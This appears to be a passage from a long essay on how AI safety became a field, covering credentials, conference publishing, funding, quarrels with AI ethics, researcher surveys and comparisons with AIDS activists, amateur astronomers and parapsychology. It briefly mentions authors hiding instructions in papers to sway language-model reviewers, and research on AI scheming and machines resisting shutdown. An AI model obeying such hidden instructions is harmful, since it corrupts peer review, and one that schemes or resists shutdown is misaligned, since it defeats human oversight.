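Among papers with known affiliations, Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often co-author work that others lead. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Most of the field's founders worked without credentials, but a place at MATS has become something like one. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard.

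Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while the next philanthropic funder appears in 10. So its judgment still matters a great deal in this part of the field, although most of the new papers don't mention Open Philanthropy.

### What publication cost

Conference papers brought safety research new readers and some of the outside checking that MIRI's work had lacked, but they also took time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Waiting for reviewers can seem a poor use of time to somebody who expects human-level AI within two years.

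Peer review is also worse than it sounds. It is difficult and unpaid, and some overworked academics hand it to ChatGPT. ICML has condemned this and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Readers have usually seen the important papers online before the conference anyway.

Krueger once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Not knowing how to write the papers is a real obstacle for people without academic training, but an experienced co-author can remove it, as Krueger did when he helped with the ICML paper. Already working with everyone they wanted to talk to is a worse reason, because existing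 collaborators are the least likely to notice a mistake they all share.

Publication also favours some questions over others. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, attacks that make models misbehave, or training models to behave well. Only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming, controlling untrusted AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, which are among the dangers that safety researchers most often give as the reason for their field. Another 37 were on agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI worked on. By contrast, the foundations of alignment made up the largest of five groups in Kirchner and colleagues' collection, where theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv.

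One explanation is that researchers choose problems with a benchmark, since 94% of the safety papers relied on automatic measurements. A benchmark makes a paper easier to write and review, but it can draw people away from questions that nobody knows how to measure yet. However, Silva left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on scheming and dangerous capabilities appears. The figures therefore show which questions get published at conferences, but don't measure how much effort people spend on the others.

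### Is the field still too insular?

An article in Transformer argues that safety researchers built their own system of training, funding and publishing, and so lost both the checks of academic science and the public trust that comes with them. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She also said the subject is now extremely popular with students.

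The article gives research on scheming as an example of the danger. A group of critics compared this research with experiments from about fifty years ago in which scientists tried to teach apes language and read too much into the apes' behaviour. The critics noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

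This criticism fits work that stays inside the community much better than it fits conference papers. If most safety papers in 2026 came from people without known ties to the older organisations, the published field can't be very closed to newcomers. But very few of those papers are about scheming, so newcomers do not yet provide much of a check where the critics wanted one.

Safety has also stayed separate from AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, even though researchers in both fields publish at the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, so many of those connections could be lost if a few researchers changed jobs.

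### Rules for evidence, and the limit on preprints

Navaie's 2026 proposal would change what researchers have to show rather than where they publish. He argues that ordinary AI papers show that a system can do something, while safety researchers often need to show that it won't do something, which takes far more evidence. Even 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and only for situations like those tested.

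His code has eight principles. Researchers should announce their plans and release their data before publication, report failures and conflicts of interest, and claim no more than the evidence supports. They should get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety result, and publish the criticism alongside the paper. They should maintain their data and models so others can use them, keep a running list of what they don't know, and label speculation clearly. Readers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. Researchers could disclose less about information that is dangerous or commercially secret, as long as they said what they had withheld and why.

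Of the ten papers in which Navaie found no independent checks, nine discussed their limitations properly, but only one met his standard for openness. A code like this could help people without credentials, since it scores the evidence and not the author. But it could also hurt them, because a hostile replication costs money and an unknown researcher may not find anyone willing to do one. Navaie recognises that the first people to adopt the code will be at a disadvantage, and suggests that conferences, funders and laboratories apply it.

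For now, many safety researchers rely on preprints. In October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each person to submitting two papers a month because it was receiving so many papers written with AI. Few individuals write that much. Most of the researchers in Kirchner and colleagues' data had fewer than five articles in total, and because the limit applies to the submitter, a co-author can often submit the next paper. The limit is most likely to affect people who work alone and publish many short results, though they can still post on a forum or their own website. The increase in papers may harm them more than the limit does, because readers with too many preprints to check are more likely to choose by the author's name or employer.

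## Disputes over who counts as an expert, 2020 to 2026

Machine learning researchers used to dismiss AI safety as the work of amateurs. By the early 2020s, safety researchers worked at leading AI companies, published at ordinary conferences and had a very large donor, so that objection was much less convincing. New critics, many of them in AI ethics, complained instead that the AI safety community had too much influence.

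### The case against a closed, well-funded group

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who helped show that commercial face-analysis software was less accurate for some groups than for others. She co-led Google's team on AI ethics until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) described effective altruism as an "overwhelmingly white male group" with alarming influence. She argued that it was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

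Wired published Gebru's article on 30 November 2022, shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Earlier that year its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed a great deal of money to effective altruist causes, including work on AI. Gieryn's account predicts this timing, since the criticism grew once the outsiders were competing for money and attention. Gebru criticized them for who they were, who paid them and what they neglected, but she did not call them amateurs.

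Funding for AI safety research comes from few sources. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. METR, which assesses AI companies' models, has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from other organisations with ties to effective altruism.

A group can also stay closed without anybody intending it. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take somebody he already knew than "a random person from the internet". That is an understandable way to save time, but it would have worked against Yudkowsky when he was an unknown person on the internet.

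Critics also object that the harms are speculative. They argue that talent, money and attention devoted to unlikely future catastrophes are not available for the harms AI already does, mostly to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". It holds only if both kinds of research draw on the same limited supply. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the conferences published about as many papers purely on ethics (2,959) as purely on safety, so safety had not crowded ethics out there. The data can't show whether it did so in newspapers or parliaments.

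Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres went further and traced the community's ideas to a set of older movements they called TESCREAL, an acronym that covers transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they said they needed a single word because the same people kept turning up in several of the movements. Their example was Bostrom, whose institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the connection she saw between eugenics and the effort to build AGI.

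David Krueger told Transformer that most academics had considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. He had also warned LessWrong readers that some claims popular on the site made established researchers think its members were on "mount stupid", a joke name for the stage when a beginner knows little but is extremely confident.

### How defenders replied

Defenders can reply that most of this criticism is about people and funding. Bostrom's choice of office doesn't affect whether a machine with the wrong goal would resist being switched off, and an argument can be sound regardless of who paid for it.

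This is right about arguments that readers can check themselves. It is less convincing when they have to take somebody's word, such as when METR reports on evidence that Anthropic has removed, or when a funder relies on a reviewer it doesn't name. In those cases it matters who the person is and who pays them. Agreement among research groups is also less impressive when they share a donor, because the donor may have chosen them for already leaning towards that conclusion.

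In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier answered the charge of insularity by pointing out that the community has members in many countries and disciplines, and that some of them develop AI and would lose money if governments regulated it strictly. The last point is his best, because people who speak against their own interests are usually easier to believe. His other points depend on a very loose definition of membership, which lets him count philosophers and journalists who have never called themselves part of the community. He also credits effective altruist chapters around the world with giving the community an international base, which is unlikely to reassure critics of effective altruism.

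Another reply is to define the field more broadly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that a field's boundaries affect which researchers the public sees as experts and which ones join political discussions. They propose that AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, research on bias, privacy and misinformation would count as AI safety, and Gebru would be a safety expert too.

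Under this definition, the founders without credentials would be a small part of a field with many professors, and officials would find it harder to consult only people who worry about extinction. But officials would still have to decide whom to ask about each topic, since a specialist in biased hiring software may know nothing about deceptive alignment, and vice versa.

Safety researchers, for their part, complain that demands from ethics for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller call this the "scoping argument." Tyndall used a similar standard against religion when he called science useful.

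Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, think both the AI safety and AI ethics sides have behaved badly at times. Some critics attribute evil intentions to the founders of AI safety, and some safety researchers dismiss ethics as non-technical and unimportant to humanity's future. The paper describes four ways the sides can deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, refusing to engage, sharing conferences while talking past each other, or working on common problems while being open about their disagreements.

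A search for common problems in the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both groups. The ethics papers all came from two ethics conferences, while the safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and some individual researchers. This selection probably exaggerates the differences between the fields, which makes the overlap more convincing.

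### Hinton and Bengio

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and many people working on AI policy objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as a sign of a new conflict over identity between people concerned about AI's present effects and people concerned about more powerful future systems.

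Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio. The two had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning.

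The 2009 AAAI panel had attributed such fears to people outside the field. By the end of May 2023, two of the three people most closely associated with modern AI had publicly endorsed them. A minister or newspaper editor could now take the risk of extinction seriously without first forming an opinion of Yudkowsky.

By Collins and Evans's standard, Hinton and Bengio were also better witnesses than Hawking, because they had contributed to the science in question. LeCun had contributed to it too, but he put the chance of such a disaster at less than 1%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The three men had won the same prize for the same work, yet LeCun disagreed almost completely with the other two, so people could not use the prize to decide whom to believe.

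The signers also committed themselves to very little, since their sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism and doesn't recommend any particular policy. It was much stronger than the open letter of 2015, which had not mentioned extinction, but a person could sign it and still reject nearly everything specific that MIRI believed. In 2024, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others published a fuller argument in *Science*, which gave critics more to examine.

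### What other researchers thought

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture of what the field believes than two prizewinners can. In a survey run in June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, and analysed 4,260 responses. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into about 50 categories. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for other misuse and 9% for misinformation.

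The 3% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2%) and people losing their agency to machines (1%). Adding these to existential risk could give as much as 10%, though one could also merge malicious use with misuse. The question also covered only people's greatest worry. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

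This helps explain why a 2023 survey by AI Impacts seems to show the opposite. Field reports that roughly 40% of its respondents gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for asking for the probabilities of things nobody can predict, and mention that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their objections are reasonable, but the two results don't conflict. Many researchers apparently consider a catastrophe possible without it being their main concern. Both surveys are also old by AI standards, and fewer than one in ten of the researchers approached in 2024 responded.

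Severin Field asked a question closer to the dispute about expertise, which was whether AI researchers know the safety literature that they accept or reject. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds came from academics and only about ten from safety researchers, most of whom were in the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field. The table gives the answers for four concepts:

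| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew at least a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

"Instrumental convergence" is Omohundro's and Bostrom's point that machines with almost any goal would try to survive and gather resources. Field's summary reports that 21% had "heard of" it, but that figure is the share who knew it fairly well. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about some difficult machine learning concepts.

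People who knew more of these terms tended to be more worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A person can also think carefully about whether machines will resist control without knowing the term used on LessWrong.

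In a small experiment, Field also had participants read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Participants' opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, Russell's explanation should have made some difference. But the text was short, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

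Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the true figure may be lower.

### The reception of a book about extinction

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent machine built with anything like current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Neither man has a doctorate, so critics could easily have dismissed the book on those grounds.

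The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, objected differently. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that no observation could prove such stories wrong. Etzioni had similarly asked Bostrom for data in 2016. When somebody posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago explained what was wrong with accepting only empirical evidence. Another found the general argument fairly convincing but thought the book presented it weakly, and wanted critics to answer the best version. A third, commenting on a post by Max Tegmark, had yet to see a convincing rebuttal.

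They all argued about the book's content. This is only weak evidence that credentials had stopped mattering, because these people already knew the community well. Matthew Barnett, for example, had suggested the game with keys and chests on the Alignment Forum. Such readers had judged Yudkowsky by his writing for years. The general public was more likely to read about his schooling, which The New York Times described in its profile of him.

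The complaint about falsifiability is partly fair. If a theory predicts that AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win, then good behaviour now can't count against it. But researchers have tested some parts of the theory, such as whether systems learn goals that their trainers did not intend. Both the objection and this reply can be made without knowing anything about the authors' education.

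### Studying the community from outside

Social scientists have meanwhile made AI safety researchers an object of study, much as Collins did with physicists. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in 2024. They looked at four places where the community forms its members and its knowledge:

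- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- competitions with cash prizes

They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share both values and methods for deciding what is true. They illustrated this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes advice from the forums, gets a job building language models and reads the community's papers in the evenings. Only later does the student notice how widely the same community influences companies, universities and governments.

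A study like this can show how the parts of a community support one another, but not whether AI safety is more closed than other fields, because Ahmed and colleagues did not examine any other community in the same depth. Physicists, for example, also train, fund and review one another. The study also gives only weak support to broader claims, such as the one in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* that this culture drives much of today's research and policy.

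Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They found that 83% of collaborations were between members of the same group. If two groups of about equal size chose their co-authors at random, that figure would be roughly half, so the result shows a real divide.

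Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are less dramatic than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 53% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random. A few prolific authors evidently connect the whole network, whatever its members work on, so the 58% figure is weak evidence that contact between the two fields is especially fragile. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Co-authorship data also can't show whether researchers read and respect people they have never worked with.

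*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, presents uncertainty about what makes somebody a safety expert as useful, because it lets people with very different backgrounds work together. The paper rejects the idea that this uncertainty is a sign of immaturity or a trick. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people, money and reputation. It combines three studies, of safety experiments, of who works with whom and of job advertisements. In the second, researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect the academic and commercial worlds.

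That fits people like Christiano, who has a doctorate, a reputation on forums and experience at a company. But the sociologists chose the papers for their network deliberately, so their study can show that such people exist and what they do, but not how common they are. Job advertisements are also limited evidence, because an organisation may not hire the kind of person it says it wants.

By 2026 academic training was common among people who study AI's harms. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI* and found that 68% had a doctorate or were working on one. They also interviewed 17 of these researchers. They found that technical researchers tended to place less value on studies of people, such as interviews and experiments, and worked less often with other disciplines. So even researchers with similar degrees disagreed about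 what counts as evidence. Bo and colleagues recruited most participants through a conference meant to unite safety and ethics, so the gap is probably wider among researchers who don't attend it.

### Distrusting people with a stake

Sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than people one step away, who see its results but not the doubts behind them. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this that we should be sceptical when somebody with a political or financial stake assesses a technology.

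The conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the observation. Closeness and having a stake are different, and an engineer with shares in an AI company has both. The rule would also exclude almost everyone. The founders of Mechanize profit from automation, MIRI raises money by warning about AI, and professors of ethics compete for grants and attention. The rule works better as a reason to ask for evidence that others can check than as a way to choose experts.

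These questions came up again in November 2026, when safety advocates used credentials as an argument against Anthropic, which had built its reputation on safety. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on it. Tegmark had already written, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, that the community was splitting into people who wanted their own side to build superintelligence first, safely, and people who wanted nobody to race.

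*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' claims that Anthropic advertises self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally, and that it has lobbied to weaken safety laws.

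The statement's website lists about 90 people with their titles, and nearly half are or were professors. They include two Nobel laureates, three Fields Medal winners and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Only Pearl won his prize for work on AI, and a mathematics medal gives its winner no special knowledge of Anthropic's policies. Some signers also have a stake. Igor Babuschkin co-founded the rival company xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes alternatives to Anthropic's models.

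The organisers' accusations don't need famous supporters, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. It is harder to judge whether the changes made Anthropic unsafe, and the list of names is a poor substitute for evidence from inside the company. METR's staff had reached a narrower and more mixed judgment in their review of Anthropic's risk report.

The signatories came from opposing sides of the old disputes. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Soares signed, and so did Torres, who had spent years attacking Soares's movement. Tom Dietterich, who as AAAI's president had doubted in 2016 that there would be an intelligence explosion, signed a text that begins with the danger of self-improving AI. He may not have changed his mind, because a person can accuse Anthropic of ignoring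 its own warnings without believing those warnings. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, presumably signed for other reasons.

About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to the Swiss news report *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). By 24 November more than 1,000 had, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By then, investors had paid more than $81 billion for Anthropic's shares, in the largest such sale on record.

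## Comparison with AIDS activists and amateur scientists

Long before anyone worked on AI safety, other people without the usual credentials tried to change or contribute to a science. AIDS activists in the United States are probably the most celebrated success, and amateur astronomers are a less celebrated one. Parapsychologists did nearly everything a new science is supposed to do, but still failed. Supporters and critics of AI safety can therefore both find a precedent that supports their view.

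### How AIDS activists got into the trials

In the late 1980s AIDS was nearly always fatal, and a clinical trial was often the only way for patients to get a promising new drug. Activists first demanded faster drug approval, and soon wanted to change the trials too. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), a sociological study that draws on interviews with both sides, describes how the activists won credibility with researchers.

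The AIDS activists started by learning the language of medicine. Mark Harrington, a member of the protest group ACT UP in New York, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, somebody handed Brenda Lein a stack of papers about a foot high on a single drug. She understood none of it at first, but after about ten readings she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so bad that a medical student would have been punished for it, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

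The activists could also speak for patients, and trials don't work unless patients cooperate. In the 1986 trial of AZT, which became the first approved drug against HIV, 145 patients got the drug and 137 got a placebo. When the researchers stopped the trial early, 19 people in the placebo group had died, compared to one in the AZT group. Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996) that some participants reportedly pooled their pills so that everybody would get some AZT. Others, in Miami, opened their capsules and tasted them to find out which they had been given, since AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet.

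This sort of behaviour can ruin a trial. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 20% to 10%, but 30% of the placebo group secretly takes it. The placebo group's death rate falls to 17%, so the difference between the groups shrinks from ten percentage points to seven. Researchers would then need roughly twice as many patients to detect it. Activists knew much more than most researchers about which rules patients would break and which trials they would refuse to join.

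Activists made moral and scientific arguments for the same demands. Early trials had enrolled mostly white, middle-class men. The activists said it was unfair to deny everyone else a chance at new drugs, and that results from such a narrow group might not apply to other patients. Researchers who were unmoved by the moral argument still had to answer the scientific one. The white share of new participants in the main government-funded trials fell from 82% in 1988 to 56% by 1994.

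Finally, the activists joined a dispute that doctors were already having. Some doctors wanted "fastidious" trials, in which very similar patients took only the drug under test. Others wanted "pragmatic" trials, with the mixture of patients and medicines that doctors see in practice. The activists took the pragmatic side and found allies among government statisticians. One of them, Susan Ellenberg, was almost afraid to approach the men in muscle shirts who were handing out ACT UP's proposals at a conference in Montreal in 1989, but she picked up a copy. She disagreed with much of it but found other parts surprisingly sensible, and she invited activists to her working group's meetings.

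Among other changes, AIDS activists won permission for participants to take other medicines during a trial. Before this, one patient had to choose between AZT, which he believed was holding off dementia, and a trial of a drug that might save his sight. With an activist's support, he asked his doctor if there was any medical reason not to take both. He ended up in a new study that alternated the two drugs. The statistician David Byar argued that other medicines need not spoil the results if researchers assign patients to groups at random, because the people who need those medicines will then be spread about evenly across the groups.

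Activists also helped run trials. In 1987 they asked Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, to recommend inhaled pentamidine for preventing a deadly pneumonia. He refused because there was no evidence that it worked. Community doctors and people with AIDS then tested it in New York and San Francisco, while the government's own trial took more than a year to start recruiting. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork and approved the treatment, the first time it had approved a drug solely on data from community-based research.

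In 1990, after a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, activists got seats on the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials. Fauci later said in the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* that the old rigid approach did not suit HIV, "and the activists knew it".

People disagree about how much political pressure mattered compared with learning the science. Epstein gives weight to both. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) argue in *Virtual diversity* that the crucial factor was how well the activists learned the science. Mostly the same people did both, so the effects are hard to separate. But women in ACT UP had much less access to officials than Harrington's group did, and their pressure still helped to change the official definition of AIDS, which had left out conditions that affect only women.

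### What expertise cost the activists

Success divided the movement. Some activists could now discuss virology with professors, while others couldn't follow their own group's meetings. Epstein, borrowing another researcher's terms, calls them "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. Education, race and sex affected who became a lay expert, and most who did were well-educated white men. In New York, members of the women's committee proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials. Harrington couldn't believe anybody would give up seats they had spent years fighting for, and he and his colleagues left to form a separate organisation, the Treatment Action Group.

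The activist experts also began to do boundary-work of their own by excluding people. Jason Heyman, who wanted to discuss alternative treatments, said that a prominent activist told him to leave the room. Some of this exclusion was reasonable, since a committee on drug trials can't discuss everything, but it made it harder for the activists to say that they spoke for patients in general. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, admitted that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

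AIDS activists could also be wrong. They had pressed the FDA to approve drugs that raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, rather than wait to see whether patients lived longer. In 1993 Concorde, a large European trial, reported on 1,749 people who had no symptoms when they joined. Those who started AZT at once had higher counts than those who waited, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 93% of those who waited. The test was imperfect because 282 people in the second group had switched to AZT early. Still, it showed that a higher count did not guarantee a longer life. Activists had found out within a few years that they had relied too much on one measure, and leading activists put more effort into getting reliable answers.

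### Amateurs who supply measurements

Amateur astronomers gained credibility more easily, partly because they asked professionals to believe much less. Many observe variable stars, whose brightness changes. Using their eyes or a camera, they compare a star with nearby stars of known brightness and send the result to the American Association of Variable Star Observers (AAVSO), which has collected such observations since 1911. According to the AAVSO's *Make a Real Contribution to Astronomy*, people have submitted more than 53 million observations, and a beginner needs only their eyes.

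Professionals need these observations because they can't point a large telescope at the same star every night for years. For example, the star Z Ursae Minoris sometimes fades without warning, so an astronomer who looked only twice might miss most of the change. RFO (2026), a public observatory in California, reports following it for a year as it faded and recovered by nearly seven magnitudes, a factor of about 600 in brightness.

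An observer's degree doesn't matter much when other people can check the observation. If one person reports that a star has faded and ten others see no change that night, the report is probably wrong. Observers can also measure their own equipment's errors. RFO photographed fields of stars with known brightness and worked out how to correct its measurements to match other observatories'. A long record can even be used to correct the professionals' catalogues. A speaker at a recent AAVSO meeting had analysed 3,185 observations that one man made of four unusually hot stars, and found that they varied more than the catalogues listed.

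People who record wildlife contribute in much the same way. According to Observation International's *Annual Report 2025*, Observation.org collects species sightings, validates them and shares them through GBIF, an international biodiversity database.

This credibility extends only to the kind of work that earned it. Someone who has accurately measured the brightness of stars for 40 years has earned trust on that subject, but not on the origin of the universe. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had no comparable measurements in 2000. They were proposing a theory of what future machines would do and asking researchers to change their priorities because of it.

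### Parapsychology

Parapsychology, the study of claimed abilities such as telepathy, shows how far a field can get by adopting the methods and institutions of science. J. B. Rhine, who had a doctorate in botany, began testing people at Duke University around 1930. He used packs of 25 cards, each showing one of five symbols, so a person who guesses gets five right on average.

In a test like this, a small effect can produce very strong statistics over many trials. If somebody averages six correct cards per pack over 100 packs, the odds against doing so by luck are more than a million to one. But the calculation rules out only luck, and a person who glimpses one or two cards in each pack will get about the same average. Critics complained that some of the early cards could be read from the back. In 1937 the president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics said that any fair attack on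 Rhine's work would have to be made on grounds other than mathematics.

Parapsychologists founded a journal in 1937 and a professional association in 1957, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science accepted as an affiliate in 1969. Many parapsychologists had doctorates and some had university posts, so they had far better credentials than the founders of AI safety. Most scientists still did not believe them, mainly because the effects tended to shrink or disappear when others repeated the experiments or tightened the controls.

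In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University published nine experiments in a leading journal. In one of them, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, before a computer had chosen the position. They were right 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Other psychologists repeated some of the experiments and did not find the effect. Many of them concluded that ordinary methods must be flawed if they could produce evidence for seeing the future, and this helped to start a broader reform of psychology. Parapsychology eventually influenced the insiders without convincing them that it was right.

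### AI safety beside the other three

The table compares the four groups, with AI safety represented mainly by its founders and the organisations they built.

| | AIDS activists | Variable-star observers | Parapsychologists | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What insiders needed from them | Patients who would join trials and keep to the rules | Observations over many nights and years | Almost nothing | Very little before 2015, then money and useful methods |
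| How soon others could check their claims | Usually within a few years | Often the same night | Within months, but the results rarely held up | Within months for existing systems, not yet for superintelligence |
| Who paid | Government for most trials; drug companies, charities and a university for community trials | Mostly the observers themselves and donors | Mostly private donors | A few large donors, later AI companies |
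| Insiders' language | Leaders learned it within a few years | They use standard measurements | Many were trained in it | Often their own terms until about 2016 |
| Institutions | Set up community trials, then joined government committees | Run their own association, which supplies professionals | Founded their own journal and association, with some university posts | Founded an institute and forums, then joined companies and conferences |
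| Whom they could claim to represent | People with AIDS, though some disputed this | Nobody | Nobody | All of humanity, which had not chosen them |

The first row probably explains most about the early years. An AIDS researcher couldn't run a trial without patients, but a machine learning researcher in 2005 could do everything they wanted without the Singularity Institute. In this respect, the institute's position was closer to Rhine's than to Harrington's. That position improved when donors began to offer grants in 2015, and again in 2017, when safety researchers showed they could train a program from people's preferences, which AI companies wanted to do for their own reasons.

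However, professors who needed the money could take it without accepting the theory, whereas doctors who changed a trial because patients wouldn't follow the rules had accepted what the activists told them about patients.

A quick test helps people's credibility only if their claims pass it. Parapsychologists could repeat a card test in an afternoon, and over time this hurt their credibility. No experiment in 2000 could have confirmed or refuted the main claim of AI safety's founders, so they didn't have to face a result like that of the Concorde trial, but they also couldn't win people over with results like those of the pentamidine trials. Later researchers found parts of the theory they could test. After agents in a video game learned the wrong goal in 2021, for example, other researchers repeated the experiment.

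Muehlhauser was right in 2011 that academics would find conventional papers easier to read, and adopting the conventions gets people a hearing. But they still need results that stand up, and parapsychology shows that good style and proper statistics are not enough without them.

AI safety researchers had a much weaker claim to represent the people affected than AIDS activists did. Patients could refuse to join a trial, and activists could bring a thousand angry people to Washington's suburbs. Activists later played a similar role in South Africa, where, according to *Situating Expertise*, members of the Treatment Action Campaign helped recruit trial participants in the poor community of Khayelitsha and supported patients in keeping to their treatment. AI safety researchers said that everybody's life was at stake, but most people had never heard of them, and future generations can't protest.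 Even the people who signed the 2023 open letter were only supporting a proposal and hadn't elected anyone to speak for them.

### Where the likeness fails

AIDS activists and researchers fought about speed, fairness and evidence, but both wanted a treatment that worked. The founders of AI safety told AI researchers that succeeding at their work might kill everyone, which is much harder to accept from a stranger, even a polite and fluent one.

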